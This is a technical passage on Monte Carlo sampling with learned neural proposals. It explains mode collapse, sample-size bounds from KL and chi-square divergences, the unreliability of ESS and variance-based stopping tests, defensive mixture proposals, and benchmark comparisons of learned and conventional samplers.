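In *mode collapse*, a trained proposal gives almost no probability to a region where the target has a substantial share. Suppose a region B holds 10 percent of the target and the rest of the space, A, holds 90 percent, but a trained network proposes B only once in a million draws. If, for simplicity, we treat A and B as single states and write the weights as $\pi/q$, a draw from A has weight 0.9 and a draw from B has weight 100,000.

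The reverse KL divergence of this proposal is only 0.105, and dropping B altogether would leave it almost unchanged.

With 10,000 draws, importance sampling misses B with probability 0.99. All the weights are then equal, the ESS is 100 percent, and the estimated share of B is 0 with an estimated standard error of 0. In the remaining 1 percent of runs, usually only one draw comes from B. Its weight is 100,000, while the other weights total about 9,000, so the estimate is 0.92 and the ESS is 1.2 samples. Neither estimate is close to the true value of 0.1. According to the variance formula of the central limit theorem, a standard error of 0.01 requires 81 million draws.

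An independent Metropolis chain that starts in A accepts every proposal, but the first proposal from B takes a million steps, on average, to appear. Once in B, the chain leaves with probability $0.9/100{,}000$ per step, so it stays for about 111,000 steps. Over many such cycles, the chain spends 10 percent of its time in B, as the theory requires.

### The exponential of the forward KL

*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that roughly $e^L$ draws are both sufficient and necessary for importance sampling, where $L = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(\pi/q)]$ is the forward KL divergence. This holds provided that the log weight is concentrated, meaning that it is usually close to its average $L$ when $x$ comes from the target.

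The sufficient half concerns the plain average $I_n(f)$ of $f$ times the weight $\pi/q$. If $n = e^{L+t}$ with $t \ge 0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|I_n(f) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\big| \le \|f\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr_\pi\!\left(\log\frac{\pi}{q} > L + \frac{t}{2}\right)}\right), \qquad \|f\| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^2]} .$$

For the necessary half, take $f = 1$, so that $I_n(1)$ is the average weight and should be close to 1. If $n = e^{L-t}$, then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1

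$$\Pr\big(I_n(1) \ge 1 - \delta\big) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{1}{1-\delta}\,\Pr_\pi\!\left(\log\frac{\pi}{q} \le L - \frac{t}{2}\right).$$

A companion theorem covers the self-normalised estimator, which can appear stable yet be wrong when there are too few draws. Let $f$ equal 1 wherever the log weight is at most $L - t/2$ and 0 elsewhere. With $n = e^{L-t}$ draws, the estimate is exactly 1 with probability at least $1 - e^{-t/2}$, however small the true probability of that region is, because the sample is unlikely to include any draws with larger weights.

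*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives an intuitive reason for the lower limit. The KL divergence of $N$ normalised weights from equal weights is at most $\log N$, which occurs when one sample has all the weight. If the target's KL divergence from the proposal is larger than $\log N$, $N$ weighted samples cannot represent the difference.

The concentration condition often holds in large systems, where the log weight is a sum of many nearly independent contributions. In the earlier example, the flow's error adds 0.01 to the divergence for every variable. The log weight is roughly Gaussian, so forward and reverse KL are about equal. With 1,000 variables, $L$ is 10 and $e^L$ is about 22,000. With 10,000 variables, $L$ is 100 and $e^L$ is about $10^{43}$. These values of $e^L$ are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because the log weight for 1,000 variables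 has a standard deviation of about 4.5, which corresponds to a factor of around 90 in either direction.

The condition fails in the two-state example. The forward KL is only 1.06, so $e^L$ is about 3, but three draws are too few to estimate the share of B. Under the target, the log weight is $-0.1$ with probability 0.9 and $11.5$ with probability 0.1, so it is never near its average. The probability under the square root therefore stays at 0.1 until $L + t/2$ reaches 11.5, and the bound on the error cannot fall below $0.63\,\|f\|$ until $n$ is about 3.5 billion. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their upper bounds may not be tight. Forward KL penalizes missed regions, but it averages the logarithm of the weight, so underproposing a tenth of the target by a factor of 100,000 adds only about 1.15 to it.

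For the share of one particular region, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a third theorem, which replaces $L$ with the divergence of the target *restricted to that region* from the proposal. This divergence splits into two parts:

$$L_B = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_B \,\|\, q_B) + \log\frac{1}{q(B)},$$

where $\pi_B$ and $q_B$ are the target and the proposal conditioned on being in B. The first part is never negative, so $e^{L_B}$ is at least $1/q(B)$, here one million. The log weight within B is constant in this example, which satisfies the concentration condition exactly. With 10,000 draws, the theorem limits the chance of an estimate anywhere near or above the true share to 10 percent. The actual chance is 1 percent.

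### The chi-square divergence

Averaging the weight itself, instead of its logarithm, gives a measure that reacts strongly to a missed region:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{q}\right] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{q}\right)^2\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) reviews the resulting bound for the self-normalised estimator. For any $f$ between $-1$ and 1, the mean squared error after $N$ draws is at most $4\rho/N$. The bound requires no concentration condition.

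In the two-state example, $\rho$ is about 10,000. After 10,000 draws the bound equals 4, the largest squared error possible, so it is uninformative. It guarantees a typical error of 0.01 only after 400 million draws, about five times as many as are actually needed to estimate the share of B that accurately.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang also prove a converse. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 there is a function $f$ for which, with probability at least $1 - N/(\alpha\rho)$, the error equals the target probability of the states whose weight exceeds $\alpha\rho$. For the two states, 1,000 draws therefore give an error of exactly 0.1 with probability at least about 0.9.

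The logarithm of $\rho$ is never smaller than the forward KL, so $\rho$ never underestimates the difficulty relative to $e^L$, but it can greatly overestimate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, with a fair coin as the proposal. Their formulas give an $e^L$ of about 3,700 and a $\rho$ of about 2.8 million. For the Gaussian proposal that underestimates the standard deviation by 30 percent, $\rho$ is infinite although the forward KL is only 0.16. Sanz-Alonso recommends the KL analysis for such cases, along with a matching version of the ESS, defined as $N$ divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights.

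Neither version of the ESS helps when the draws miss B. The usual ESS estimates $N/\rho$, as Sanz-Alonso and Wang explain. With 10,000 draws the true value of $N/\rho$ is 1, but estimating $\rho$ from draws that all come from A gives an ESS of 10,000. The KL version also gives 10,000.

Variance and KL divergence agree on some problems. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, study the probability of rare events in systems with weak noise, using proposals centred on the most likely configuration that produces the event. Both measures give the same growth in the required number of samples as the noise shrinks. Their variance analysis of the standard proposal assumes that one such configuration dominates. Otherwise, they note, the proposal can do worse than sampling the system directly.

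### Why the empirical variance is not a stopping test

None of these quantities is available in practice, because computing $L$ or $\rho$ requires knowing the target well. Many people instead estimate the variance from the draws and stop when it is small. With $w_i = \pi(x_i)/q(x_i)$, a natural estimate for the plain average $I_n(f)$ is

$$v_n(f) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^2 f(x_i)^2 - \frac{I_n(f)^2}{n} .$$

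Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is unsound. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a sample size $n \le \varepsilon^{-2}\,2^{1+\varepsilon^{-3}}$ such that, for every target, every proposal and every $f$ with $\|f\| \le 1$, $v_n(f) < \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - 4\varepsilon$. The test will therefore probably indicate convergence by a sample size that does not depend on the problem, but actual convergence can require arbitrarily many samples.

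In Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem, the bound on $n$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is about $2 \times 10^{303}$, and they do not know whether a realistic number could replace it. The theorem also covers only the unnormalised $v_n$. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that the self-normalised versions most practitioners use have the same fault, but they have no proof. They expect estimates of the KL divergence to fail in a similar way, since any test built on importance sampling relies on the accuracy it is supposed to check. A small $v_n$ is necessary for convergence but not sufficient.

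Small examples show the fault at ordinary sample sizes. In the coin problem, the average weight, whose true value is 1, was estimated with up to a million draws. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout and was a misleading guide to the actual error. In the two-state example, 10,000 draws that miss B give an average weight of 0.9 instead of 1, yet $v_n(1)$ and the self-normalised error bar are both zero.

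As an alternative, they propose $q_n$, the largest single weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated runs of size $n$. The user accepts $n as large enough if $q_n$ is below a threshold such as 0.01. This test worked well on the coin problem. They prove that a small $q_n$ is necessary for convergence, and argue that it is usually sufficient when the log weight is concentrated. They also give a counterexample, in which the proposal is uniform over many points and the target puts half its probability on one of them. The two-state example is of the same type. For runs of 10,000 draws, its $q_n$ is about 0.009, which just passes. A user who estimated $q_n$ from 500 repeated runs would probably find B, but only because those runs total five million draws.

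### How fast the chain converges

For independent Metropolis chains, the bound $(1 - 1/M)^n$ from the previous section depends on the target and proposal only through the largest weight, $M = \max_x \pi(x)/q(x)$. Brofos and colleagues write the bound as $2(1 - 1/M)^n$, but the factor of 2 is unnecessary if the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the chain and the target assign to any event.

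The proof is short. From any state $x$, the probability density of moving to a different state $y$ is

$$q(y)\min\left(1, \frac{w(y)}{w(x)}\right) \ge q(y)\,\frac{w(y)}{M} = \frac{\pi(y)}{M}.$$

Each step is therefore equivalent to tossing a coin that comes up heads with probability $1/M$. On heads, the chain draws a fresh state exactly from the target, and on tails it does something else. After the first heads, the chain has the target distribution, and the probability of no heads in $n$ steps is $(1 - 1/M)^n$.

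Wang (2020), in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*, shows that the bound cannot be improved. On continuous spaces, the distance from the worst starting point is exactly $(1 - 1/M)^n$. On discrete spaces, the rate is the same but the constant in front can be smaller. In the two-state example, $M$ is 100,000, and a chain that starts in A is at distance $0.1\,(1 - 1/M)^n$. Its probability of being in B is 0.0095 after 10,000 steps and reaches 0.09 only after 230,000.

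Brofos and colleagues point out that $M$ is finite whenever the space is closed and bounded, both densities are continuous, and the proposal covers the target. A finite $M$ is enough for the limit theorem, but these conditions don't bound how large $M$, and therefore the running time, can be.

Mengersen and Tweedie proved in 1996 that an independent Metropolis chain converges geometrically, with the distance shrinking at least as fast as $r^n$ for some $r < 1$, if and only if the weights are bounded. For unbounded weights, Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024) show in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* that if the average of $w^p$ under the proposal is finite for some $p > 1$, the distance falls at least as fast as $n^{-(p-1)}$, up to a constant. For a standard Gaussian target and a Gaussian proposal with standard deviation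 $s < 1$, this condition holds for any $p$ below $1/(1-s^2)$. With $s = 0.9$ the distance falls roughly as $n^{-4.3}$. With $s = 0.7$ it falls roughly as $n^{-0.96}$, so each tenfold reduction takes about eleven times as many steps.

Deligiannidis and colleagues also compare the chain with importance sampling. Importance sampling has the smaller variance in long runs. Estimating the share of B with a standard error of 0.01 takes 81 million draws, compared with 180 million chain steps. The chain has less bias, in the sense that the distribution of its last state is usually closer to the target than that of one state resampled from the same number of weighted draws. The advantage is tiny in the two-state example, where after 10,000 draws the chain's last state is in B with probability 0.0095 and a resampled state with probability 0.0091. The correct value is 0.1.

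*A New Perspective on Reverse Diffusion for Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) does not assume bounded weights and instead treats sustained high acceptance as evidence that the proposal is already close to the target. The two-state chain is a counterexample, because it typically accepts every proposal for hundreds of thousands of steps, and its acceptance rate drops sharply only when it reaches the region it had been missing.

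### Sequential Monte Carlo

SMC divides one large correction into many small ones, which can reduce the number of particles enormously. Marion, Mathews and Schmidler (2018), in *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators*, analyse a version with $S$ stages that moves each particle by $t$ steps of a Markov chain after every resampling. Let $R$ be an upper bound on the normalised weights at every stage. For any $f$ between $-1$ and 1, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least 3/4 if two conditions hold. The number of particles must satisfy

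$$N \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log(128S)\,\max\left(9R^2, \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

and $t$ must be large enough for the chain at each stage to come within $1/(8NS)$ of that stage's target, from any starting distribution that gives no event more than twice its target probability. Repeating the whole run and taking the median estimate raises the 3/4 as close to 1 as desired.

Suppose 20 stages lead from the network's distribution to the two-state target, each applying a twentieth of the log weight. The largest weight per stage is then about 1.8 instead of 100,000, and for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the formula gives 1,570 particles. But 1,570 draws from the network almost certainly include none from B, so the moves have to find it. If these are Metropolis steps that use the same network as their proposal, the theorem requires about 1.3 million steps per particle in the last stage, or two billion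 in total. The bound is only a sufficient condition, so fewer steps may be enough. Still, dividing the correction into stages only shifts the difficulty of the missed region from the weights to the moves.

*Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators on Multimodal Target Distributions* (2022), a later analysis that takes a similar approach, requires the moves to mix only within each region, but its bound on the number of particles contains additional factors. The particles then have to represent every region from early on. The 1,000-particle runs of Nguyen and colleagues usually failed to do this when they lost the far peak.

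### Adding a broad proposal

The best reply to all these examples is a defensive mixture, which reserves a share $\alpha$ of the draws for a broad distribution $p_0$ such as the prior:

$$q_\alpha(x) = \alpha\,p_0(x) + (1-\alpha)\,q(x).$$

Mixture proposals are much older than neural ones. Chatterjee and Diaconis mention a version by Hesterberg, which Owen and Zhou later combined with other ways of reducing variance.

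Suppose $p_0$ is a prior that gives B a probability of 5 percent, and $\alpha$ is 10 percent. The mixture proposes B with probability 0.005, so about 50 of 10,000 draws fall in B.

| | Network alone | With 10% of draws from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of draws in B, out of 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Probability of missing B | 0.99 | about $10^{-22}$ |
| Largest weight $M$ | 100,000 | 20 |
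| $\rho$ | 10,000 | 2.8 |
| Typical ESS | 100% | 36% |
| Typical estimate of the share of B | 0 | 0.10 ± 0.013 |

The ESS falls to about a third when the answer becomes correct, so a user who chose between the two proposals by ESS would choose the wrong one.

The general bound takes one line to derive. Since $q_\alpha$ is at least $\alpha p_0$ everywhere, and also at least $(1-\alpha)q$,

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{q_\alpha(x)} \le \min\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\pi(x)}{p_0(x)},\; \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

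The largest weight $M$ is therefore at most $1/\alpha$ times that of the broad sampler. The same holds for $\rho$ and for the variance in the central limit theorem, whatever $f$ is, because each of them is an average of $\pi/q_\alpha$ multiplied by something that does not depend on the proposal. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a useless network costs at most a factor of ten in draws compared with using the prior alone. If the network is excellent, the mixture needs at most 11 percent more draws than the network by itself. (These factors count draws. Each draw also requires evaluating the network's density, which takes time even when the draw came from the prior.)

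This is the most precise form of the claim that a bad network harms only speed, and it holds at finite sample sizes. But the factor multiplies the computing that the broad sampler needs, and people train networks mostly for problems where that amount is already infeasible. Sanz-Alonso and Wang derive a formula for $\rho$ when the model is linear with Gaussian noise and the proposal is the prior. For five unknowns with standard Gaussian priors, each measured directly with a noise of 0.01, $\rho$ is about 1.8 billion even in the most favourable case, where every measurement is at the centre of its prior. Each further unknown of this kind multiplies $\rho$ by 71. In such a problem, a mixture with the prior guarantees only that a bad network needs at most ten times as much computing as the prior alone, which is already infeasible.

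The mixture thus protects well against missing regions that a broad sampler would find in reasonable time. But if the prior also has only a one-in-a-million chance of proposing B, drawing 10 percent of proposals from it barely changes the failure.

### Limits for any sampler

Could a cleverer sampler replace the prior and find every region quickly? Not for all targets. Chak (2025), in *On theoretical guarantees and a blessing of dimensionality for nonconvex sampling*, considers algorithms that learn about a target only by evaluating the log density and its gradient at chosen points. The class includes importance sampling, tempering and SMC. For every such algorithm that someone fixes in advance, there is a smooth target with $d$ variables, and a bounded function $f$, for which the estimate is wrong on average by at least an eighth of the maximum of $|f|$ unless the number of evaluations exceeds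 about

$$\frac{1.082^{\,d}}{5\sqrt{d+2}} .$$

The theorem applies to estimates that are weighted averages of $f$. With 100 variables the number is only 53, which is too small for the theorem to matter in practice. With 500 variables it is about $10^{15}$.

Each target in the proof combines a wide Gaussian with a narrow one that has at least a quarter of the probability and lies away from the centre in some direction. The number of clearly separate directions grows exponentially with $d$, and evaluating the density in one direction gives no information about the others. An algorithm that makes too few evaluations leaves some directions unexplored, and the narrow Gaussian may lie in one of them.

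The theorem requires the starting point, the procedure and the form of the estimator to be fixed before the target is known. Chak notes that it no longer applies if accurate prior information about the target helped to choose them. The source of a neural proposal's training data therefore matters. A network trained on reverse KL learns about the target only by evaluating it, so the training is part of the algorithm and its evaluations count towards the total. Inference compilation trains on runs of the program, which can reveal where the peaks lie without any search, as long as the real data resemble the simulated data.

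Chak also shows that the number of evaluations need only grow polynomially with $d$ if the irregular part of the target lies within a ball whose radius is at most a small multiple of $\sqrt{d}$ and the log density is well behaved outside it. The method is to flatten the density inside the ball, sample the flattened version with an ordinary Markov chain, and correct with importance weights. The lower bound applies to the worst target in a broad class, so a particular scientific problem may be far easier.

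### Guarantees that hold at any time

Rejection sampling uses the same target and proposal densities as the other methods, but every sample it accepts comes exactly from the target, even when the number of samples is finite. It requires a known constant $C$ with $\gamma(x) \le C\,q(x)$ everywhere. The sampler draws $x$ from $q$, accepts it with probability $\gamma(x)/(C\,q(x))$, and tries again otherwise. The quality of the network affects only the number of attempts, which is random and averages $C/Z$ per accepted sample.

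With the smallest valid constant, rejection sampling takes an average of 100,000 attempts per sample in the two-state example, so a run of 10,000 attempts returns no samples with probability 0.90. The user can then see that the method has failed, whereas importance sampling gives a wrong answer that looks reliable.

The drawback of rejection sampling is that it needs a constant that bounds the weights, and Deligiannidis and colleagues mention it as an option only when that constant is *known*. An estimate from past draws is not enough. After 10,000 draws from A, the largest weight seen is 0.9, and a sampler that used this as its bound would accept every draw from A. A defensive mixture can supply a valid constant. If $p_0$ is the prior and the likelihood never exceeds $\ell$, then $C = \ell/\alpha$ is always large enough. In the two-state example with the prior mixed in, a bound of 20 on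 $\pi/q_\alpha$ yields about 500 exact samples from 10,000 attempts. On the problem with five precise measurements, the same construction would be exact but would almost never return a sample.

Other methods remove bias but no longer have a fixed running time. Deligiannidis and colleagues study one that runs two Metropolis chains with shared random numbers until they meet, then adds correction terms that make the expected value of the result exact. An unbiased result can still be wrong in nearly every run. In the two-state example, both chains would nearly always start in A, meet at once and return a share of 0 for B. The average is correct only because rare runs have very large corrections.

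The average weight has a finite-time guarantee too, but in one direction only. It is never negative and its expected value is exactly $Z$, so Markov's inequality gives, for any network and any number of draws,

$$\Pr\big(\hat Z \ge k Z\big) \le \frac{1}{k} .$$

$\hat Z/20$ is therefore a lower bound on $Z$ with probability at least 95 percent. No such inequality limits how far $\hat Z$ can fall below $Z$. In the two-state example, $\hat Z$ is $0.9\,Z$ in 99 percent of runs and about $11\,Z$ in most of the rest. If B held 99 percent of the target instead of 10 percent, and the network still proposed it once in a million draws, 99 percent of runs would give $0.01\,Z$.

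## Benchmark experiments: how much learned proposals help

The error bounds depend on how badly the network fits the target, which nobody knows in advance for a real problem. Experiments can measure how much a learned proposal helps on particular targets. The most informative ones change only the proposal and keep the target fixed, so that a difference in speed comes from the network.

### Signals with an unknown number of parts

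In August 2026, Sasli and colleagues reported such a comparison for their wave-packet sampler. They added a simulated signal from two merging black holes to simulated detector noise. The sampler had to infer the number of packets in the signal, up to 40, along with five parameters for each packet and four shared ones. Both arms used *parallel tempering*, which runs chains at several temperatures and lets them exchange states, and the same moves for adjusting existing packets. They differed only in the *birth* move, which adds a packet. One arm proposed the new packet with a normalizing flow trained on the chain's history, while the other used a hand-tuned rule that fitted it to the *residual*, the part of the data that the current packets leave unexplained.

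Each arm had ten runs with different random seeds. A run stopped when it met three conditions fixed in advance, or at 72,000 steps at the latest. First, the chain had to be at least 50 times as long as its autocorrelation time (roughly, the number of steps between nearly independent states). Second, its ESS had to be at least 3,000. Third, the distribution of the number of packets had to be similar in the chain's first and second halves, with every event's probability differing by less than 0.02.

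| | Hand-tuned births | Learned births |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that met the rule | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Steps those runs needed | 61,400 | 12,000 to 49,200 |
| Difference between halves in the other runs | 0.022 to 0.040 | 0.024 to 0.070 |
| Autocorrelation time of runs that reached 72,000 steps | 61.9 to 78.2 | 51.3 to 55.3 |
| Acceptance rate of births and deaths | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Seconds per iteration | 0.234 | 0.199, including retraining |

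At equal run lengths, the two arms reconstructed the signal equally well, so the gain is in speed alone.

The gain is probably real but smaller than the first two rows suggest. If the arms were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in favour of the flow about 3 percent of the time, or 5.7 percent in a two-sided test. The rule is noisy because the two halves of a finite run differ even when the chain has converged. Across 54 similar runs, the median difference was 0.06 at 24,000 steps and shrank roughly as one over the square root of the length. At 72,000 steps, that scaling gives about 0.035, which is still above the threshold, so a run needs some luck to meet the rule. Several runs with hand-tuned births narrowly missed it, and the worst miss was a run with learned births.

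The autocorrelation times are better evidence. Their ranges do not overlap, even though the four flow runs in that row are the ones that failed to stop early. These times imply that learned births make the chain mix 1.1 to 1.5 times faster. This estimate is uncertain too, since Sasli and colleagues saw autocorrelation times vary by about 30 percent between runs with identical settings.

### Why the same network helps late but not early

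Write $\theta$ for the current packets, $u$ for a new one, $\mathcal{L}$ for the likelihood and $p$ for the prior. Sasli and colleagues start from the birth proposal

$$g^*(u \mid \theta) \propto \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta \cup u)}{\mathcal{L}(\theta)}\,p(u),$$

under which the chance of acceptance is the same for every $u$. This proposal depends on $\theta$ through the residual. Their flow does not take $\theta$ as an input, so it proposes from the same distribution whatever the current fit looks like.

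Suppose the signal has one burst at 1 second and another at 2 seconds, and the chain has found only the first. The next packet belongs at 2 seconds, but a flow trained on the chain's history mostly proposes packets near 1 second, and more training on the same history doesn't help. Once both bursts are in the fit, the residual is mostly noise and gives little guidance about where to add a packet. The chain must still remove and add packets to find out how many the data support. They argue that it does this fastest when the proposed packets follow the distribution of single packets in the posterior, which the flow has learned by then. They assume that packets depend only weakly on one another, and they do not claim the argument as a theorem.

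Measurements of the early phase agree with this. After 400 steps, runs with hand-tuned births typically had four or five packets, while runs with learned births had two or three, although each arm had only two seeds. In a harder problem with 30 overlapping packets, the chain never got past this phase in the available time, and the hand-tuned births stayed ahead. The obvious next step is to switch from hand-tuned to learned births partway through a run, but nobody had tested this.

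To test whether the benefit came from births, Sasli and colleagues used the flow only to propose replacements for existing packets and left births to the hand-tuned rule. None of the 13 runs met the stopping rule, and fewer within-model moves succeeded. In another variant, they kept the hand-tuned births but let the sampler learn the distribution of one parameter, the number of cycles in a packet, and two of ten runs met the stopping rule. They conclude that the flow helps by learning all five parameters jointly. The evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a gap between two and six successes about 8 percent of the time.

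A learned proposal also helps little when the move it supplies is not the bottleneck. On an 11-parameter problem with a simulated signal for a space-based detector, a flow raised the acceptance rate from 0.085 to 0.124 but did not materially increase the ESS, because parallel tempering already decorrelated the chain within a few steps.

### Proposals or new coordinates

A flow can propose whole states or supply new coordinates in which a local sampler takes its steps. *On Sampling with Approximate Transport Maps* (Grenioux, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tests both uses with the same flows on the same targets.

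They began with a 128-dimensional Gaussian whose spread differs greatly between directions. They wrote down a flow with an adjustable error instead of training one, so that they could control its quality exactly. With a perfect flow, importance sampling gave the most accurate results. As the flow became too wide or too narrow, the local sampler in the flow's coordinates soon did better than independent proposals. With a poor flow, this local sampler still did better than a local sampler with no flow, but the chain using independent proposals rejected almost all of them and did worse than both. Drawing several candidates per step, as the sampler of Samsonov and colleagues does, made independent proposals more tolerant of error but did not change the pattern.

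Separate peaks reversed the ranking. On four equal Gaussians, independent proposals recovered the correct shares in up to 256 dimensions, although their acceptance rate fell as the dimension grew. Gradient-guided local steps in the new coordinates often failed to get from one peak to another. Grenioux and colleagues explain why with a one-dimensional example. Let the target be two equal Gaussians centred at $-a$ and $a$, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. The increasing map that turns a standard Gaussian into this target has the slope

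$$\sigma\,e^{a^2/2\sigma^2}$$

at the midpoint. For peaks eight standard deviations apart, the slope is about 3,000. A trained network is unlikely to be that steep in the right place, and if it falls short, a barrier remains between the peaks in the new coordinates. An independent proposal does not have to cross the barrier step by step.

The results on applied problems were similar but less consistent. In a logistic regression on credit data, the average log density of held-out data (higher is better) was −191.1 with new coordinates, −208.5 with independent proposals and −209.7 with no flow. For a one-dimensional field with two typical shapes, on grids of 64 to 256 points, gradient-guided steps in the new coordinates never left the shape they started in, while independent proposals moved between both. Independent proposals were also more accurate within a single shape, unlike on the Gaussian.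 Grenioux and colleagues consider neither approach reliable when a target has both many dimensions and several peaks.

### Spin glasses and graph colouring

The four Gaussians are an easy example of a target with many peaks, because the flow could train on exact samples. In *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems*, Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues (2022) looked for targets that are hard for ordinary local moves and tested whether a network removes the difficulty.

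Ciarella and colleagues first tested a small spin glass, a $10 \times 10$ grid of binary variables in which some neighbours tend to agree and others to disagree. At a fairly low temperature, a local Markov chain took about 0.12 seconds on a laptop to lose half its correlation. A chain with proposals from an autoregressive network took about a thousandth of a second, making it roughly a hundred times faster, and its advantage grew as the temperature fell. But the researchers suspect that a system this small is not really hard, since a specialised algorithm finds its lowest-energy states quickly.

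The second target was a graph with 250 nodes, each connected to 40 others on average. Every node has one of ten colours, and the energy is the number of connected pairs with the same colour. Below a temperature of about 0.18, the time a local chain needs grows exponentially with the size of the graph. The learned proposals failed well above that temperature, in two different ways:

- A network trained on 100,000 samples from long local runs kept the right variety but proposed colourings with too many clashes. Its acceptance rate fell exponentially as the temperature dropped, and at 0.5 the method no longer worked. Larger networks overfitted.
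- A network trained on reverse KL needed no samples and kept a good acceptance rate, but successive states stayed correlated. It had learned a small part of the target, and the chain moved around inside that part.

The first failure is immediately obvious from the many rejections, but anyone who checks only the acceptance rate would mistake the second for success. The first is also more discouraging for attempts to train a network at high temperature and then cool it gradually, because the network failed even when trained on samples from the correct distribution. The experiments cover only a few architectures from 2022, and a better one might do more. Still, the lower bound by Chak suggests that for some targets no improvement in design will be enough.

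### Comparisons with tempered samplers

A single-temperature local chain is a weak baseline on a target with many peaks. In *No Trick, No Treat*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) used a stronger one. They ran parallel tempering on a mixture of 40 Gaussians, then trained a diffusion model on the samples so that it could generate new ones with little compute. Almost all the networks they tested that learn directly from the target density needed several orders of magnitude more target evaluations than this baseline.

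A second experiment helps explain the gap. Most of the successful networks contain a term that follows the gradient of the log target, so early in training they behave much like a gradient-guided Markov chain. He et al. (2025) removed this term and measured the mismatch between the networks' samples and the target. The mismatch rose from 0.074 to 1.5 for one design trained on reverse KL, and from 0.054 to 4.4 with another training objective. The untrained networks had covered all the target's peaks, so the networks lost peaks during training. Giving the network the value of the log density instead of its gradient did not help.

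They then trained a network without the gradient term to imitate a good sampler, which brought the mismatch to 0.121. Further training with two of the objectives reduced it to about 0.015, while reverse KL increased it to 0.333. Another kind of objective hardly needed the gradient term, but it worked only with a carefully chosen starting distribution and intermediate targets.

He et al. (2025) conclude that many networks trained "without data" in effect run MCMC inefficiently during training. For now, they recommend running MCMC first and fitting a network afterwards. They compared efficiency on a single mixture, so the efficiency ratio could be very different for other targets.

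SMC with gradually changing targets, often called annealed SMC, is the other natural baseline. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a large-scale evaluation of learned samplers. In the comparisons described earlier, annealed SMC beat the flow of Cabezas and colleagues but had mixed results against the Sequential Score Sampler.

The experiment by Sasli and colleagues differs in that both arms use parallel tempering, with temperatures that adapt during the run. The modest improvement from learned births therefore adds to what tempering already achieves. Using a network this way seems more promising than replacing the tempered sampler altogether.

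### The cost of training

Suppose training takes a time $T$, and that an independent sample then takes a time $t_q$ with the network and $t_0$ without it. The network saves time overall only if the user needs more than

$$n = \frac{T}{t_0 - t_q}$$

independent samples. Ciarella and colleagues give training times for their spin glass, about five minutes per temperature. With $t_0 = 0.12$ and $t_q = 0.001$ seconds, the break-even point is about 2,500 samples. Their procedure starts at a higher temperature and retrains at each step down, so at least five rounds of training precede the comparison, and the figure is closer to 12,600. Someone who wants a simple average to within a few percent needs far fewer samples than that. At lower temperatures, where the local chain becomes extremely slow, training pays for itself almost at once.

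Other studies differ in what computation they count. Grenioux et al. compare samplers at equal numbers of samples, leave out training, and note that local steps in the new coordinates usually take longer than independent proposals. He et al. (2025) count evaluations of the target, including those made during training. That is the right measure when each evaluation is a slow simulation, but it ignores the time spent on the network. Sasli et al. include retraining in their timings and still find the sampler with learned proposals slightly faster per iteration.

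Even measurements on identical hardware can mislead. On a fixed-size gravitational-wave problem, the software of Sasli and colleagues took 11 minutes to reproduce a result that took a standard package 73 minutes. The speedup came from a faster way of computing the likelihood, and their sampler took 169 minutes when it used the same likelihood as the standard package. They also found that after routine maintenance on their computing cluster, every configuration mixed about three times more slowly per step, although the likelihood values were bit-for-bit identical. They therefore compare only runs made after the maintenance.

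### Targets with known answers

A benchmark can show that a sampler missed a region only if someone knows the region exists. In *Fixed-Point Neural Samplers on Discrete Spaces*, He, Blessing and colleagues (2026) test their sampler, DIG-IN, on a model of magnetism with $25 \times 25$ spins that each point up or down. At low temperature nearly all the spins agree, so the target is known to have two peaks, and by symmetry each has half the probability. The table compares DIG-IN with three earlier neural samplers at that temperature, averaged over three runs. The last column is the distance between the sampled and correct shares of the two peaks.

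| Sampler | ESS as a fraction | Error in log Z | Error in the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDNS | 0.983 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| PDNS | 0.988 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| LEAPS | 0.000 | 10.7 | 0.023 |
| DIG-IN | 0.979 | 0.0008 | 0.014 |

MDNS and PDNS sampled only one of the two peaks. Their error in $\log Z$ is $\log 2$, as expected when half the target is missing, but their ESS is slightly higher than DIG-IN's.

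DIG-IN clearly improves on the other neural samplers, but this test did not include parallel tempering, so it does not show that DIG-IN saves time over a conventional method. All four samplers trained for the same number of gradient steps, but the computation per step can differ greatly. DIG-IN learns from the energies of all configurations that can be reached by changing any one variable. For a small molecule with 60 coordinates, each divided into 64 bins, that means 3,840 energy evaluations per configuration.

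Other benchmarks use mixtures whose peaks the designers placed themselves, or take their reference from a long conventional run. He and colleagues (2026) take the reference for their molecules from a long parallel tempering run. Such a reference exists only where a conventional sampler has already succeeded, so these tests provide the least evidence about the problems for which people most want a network.

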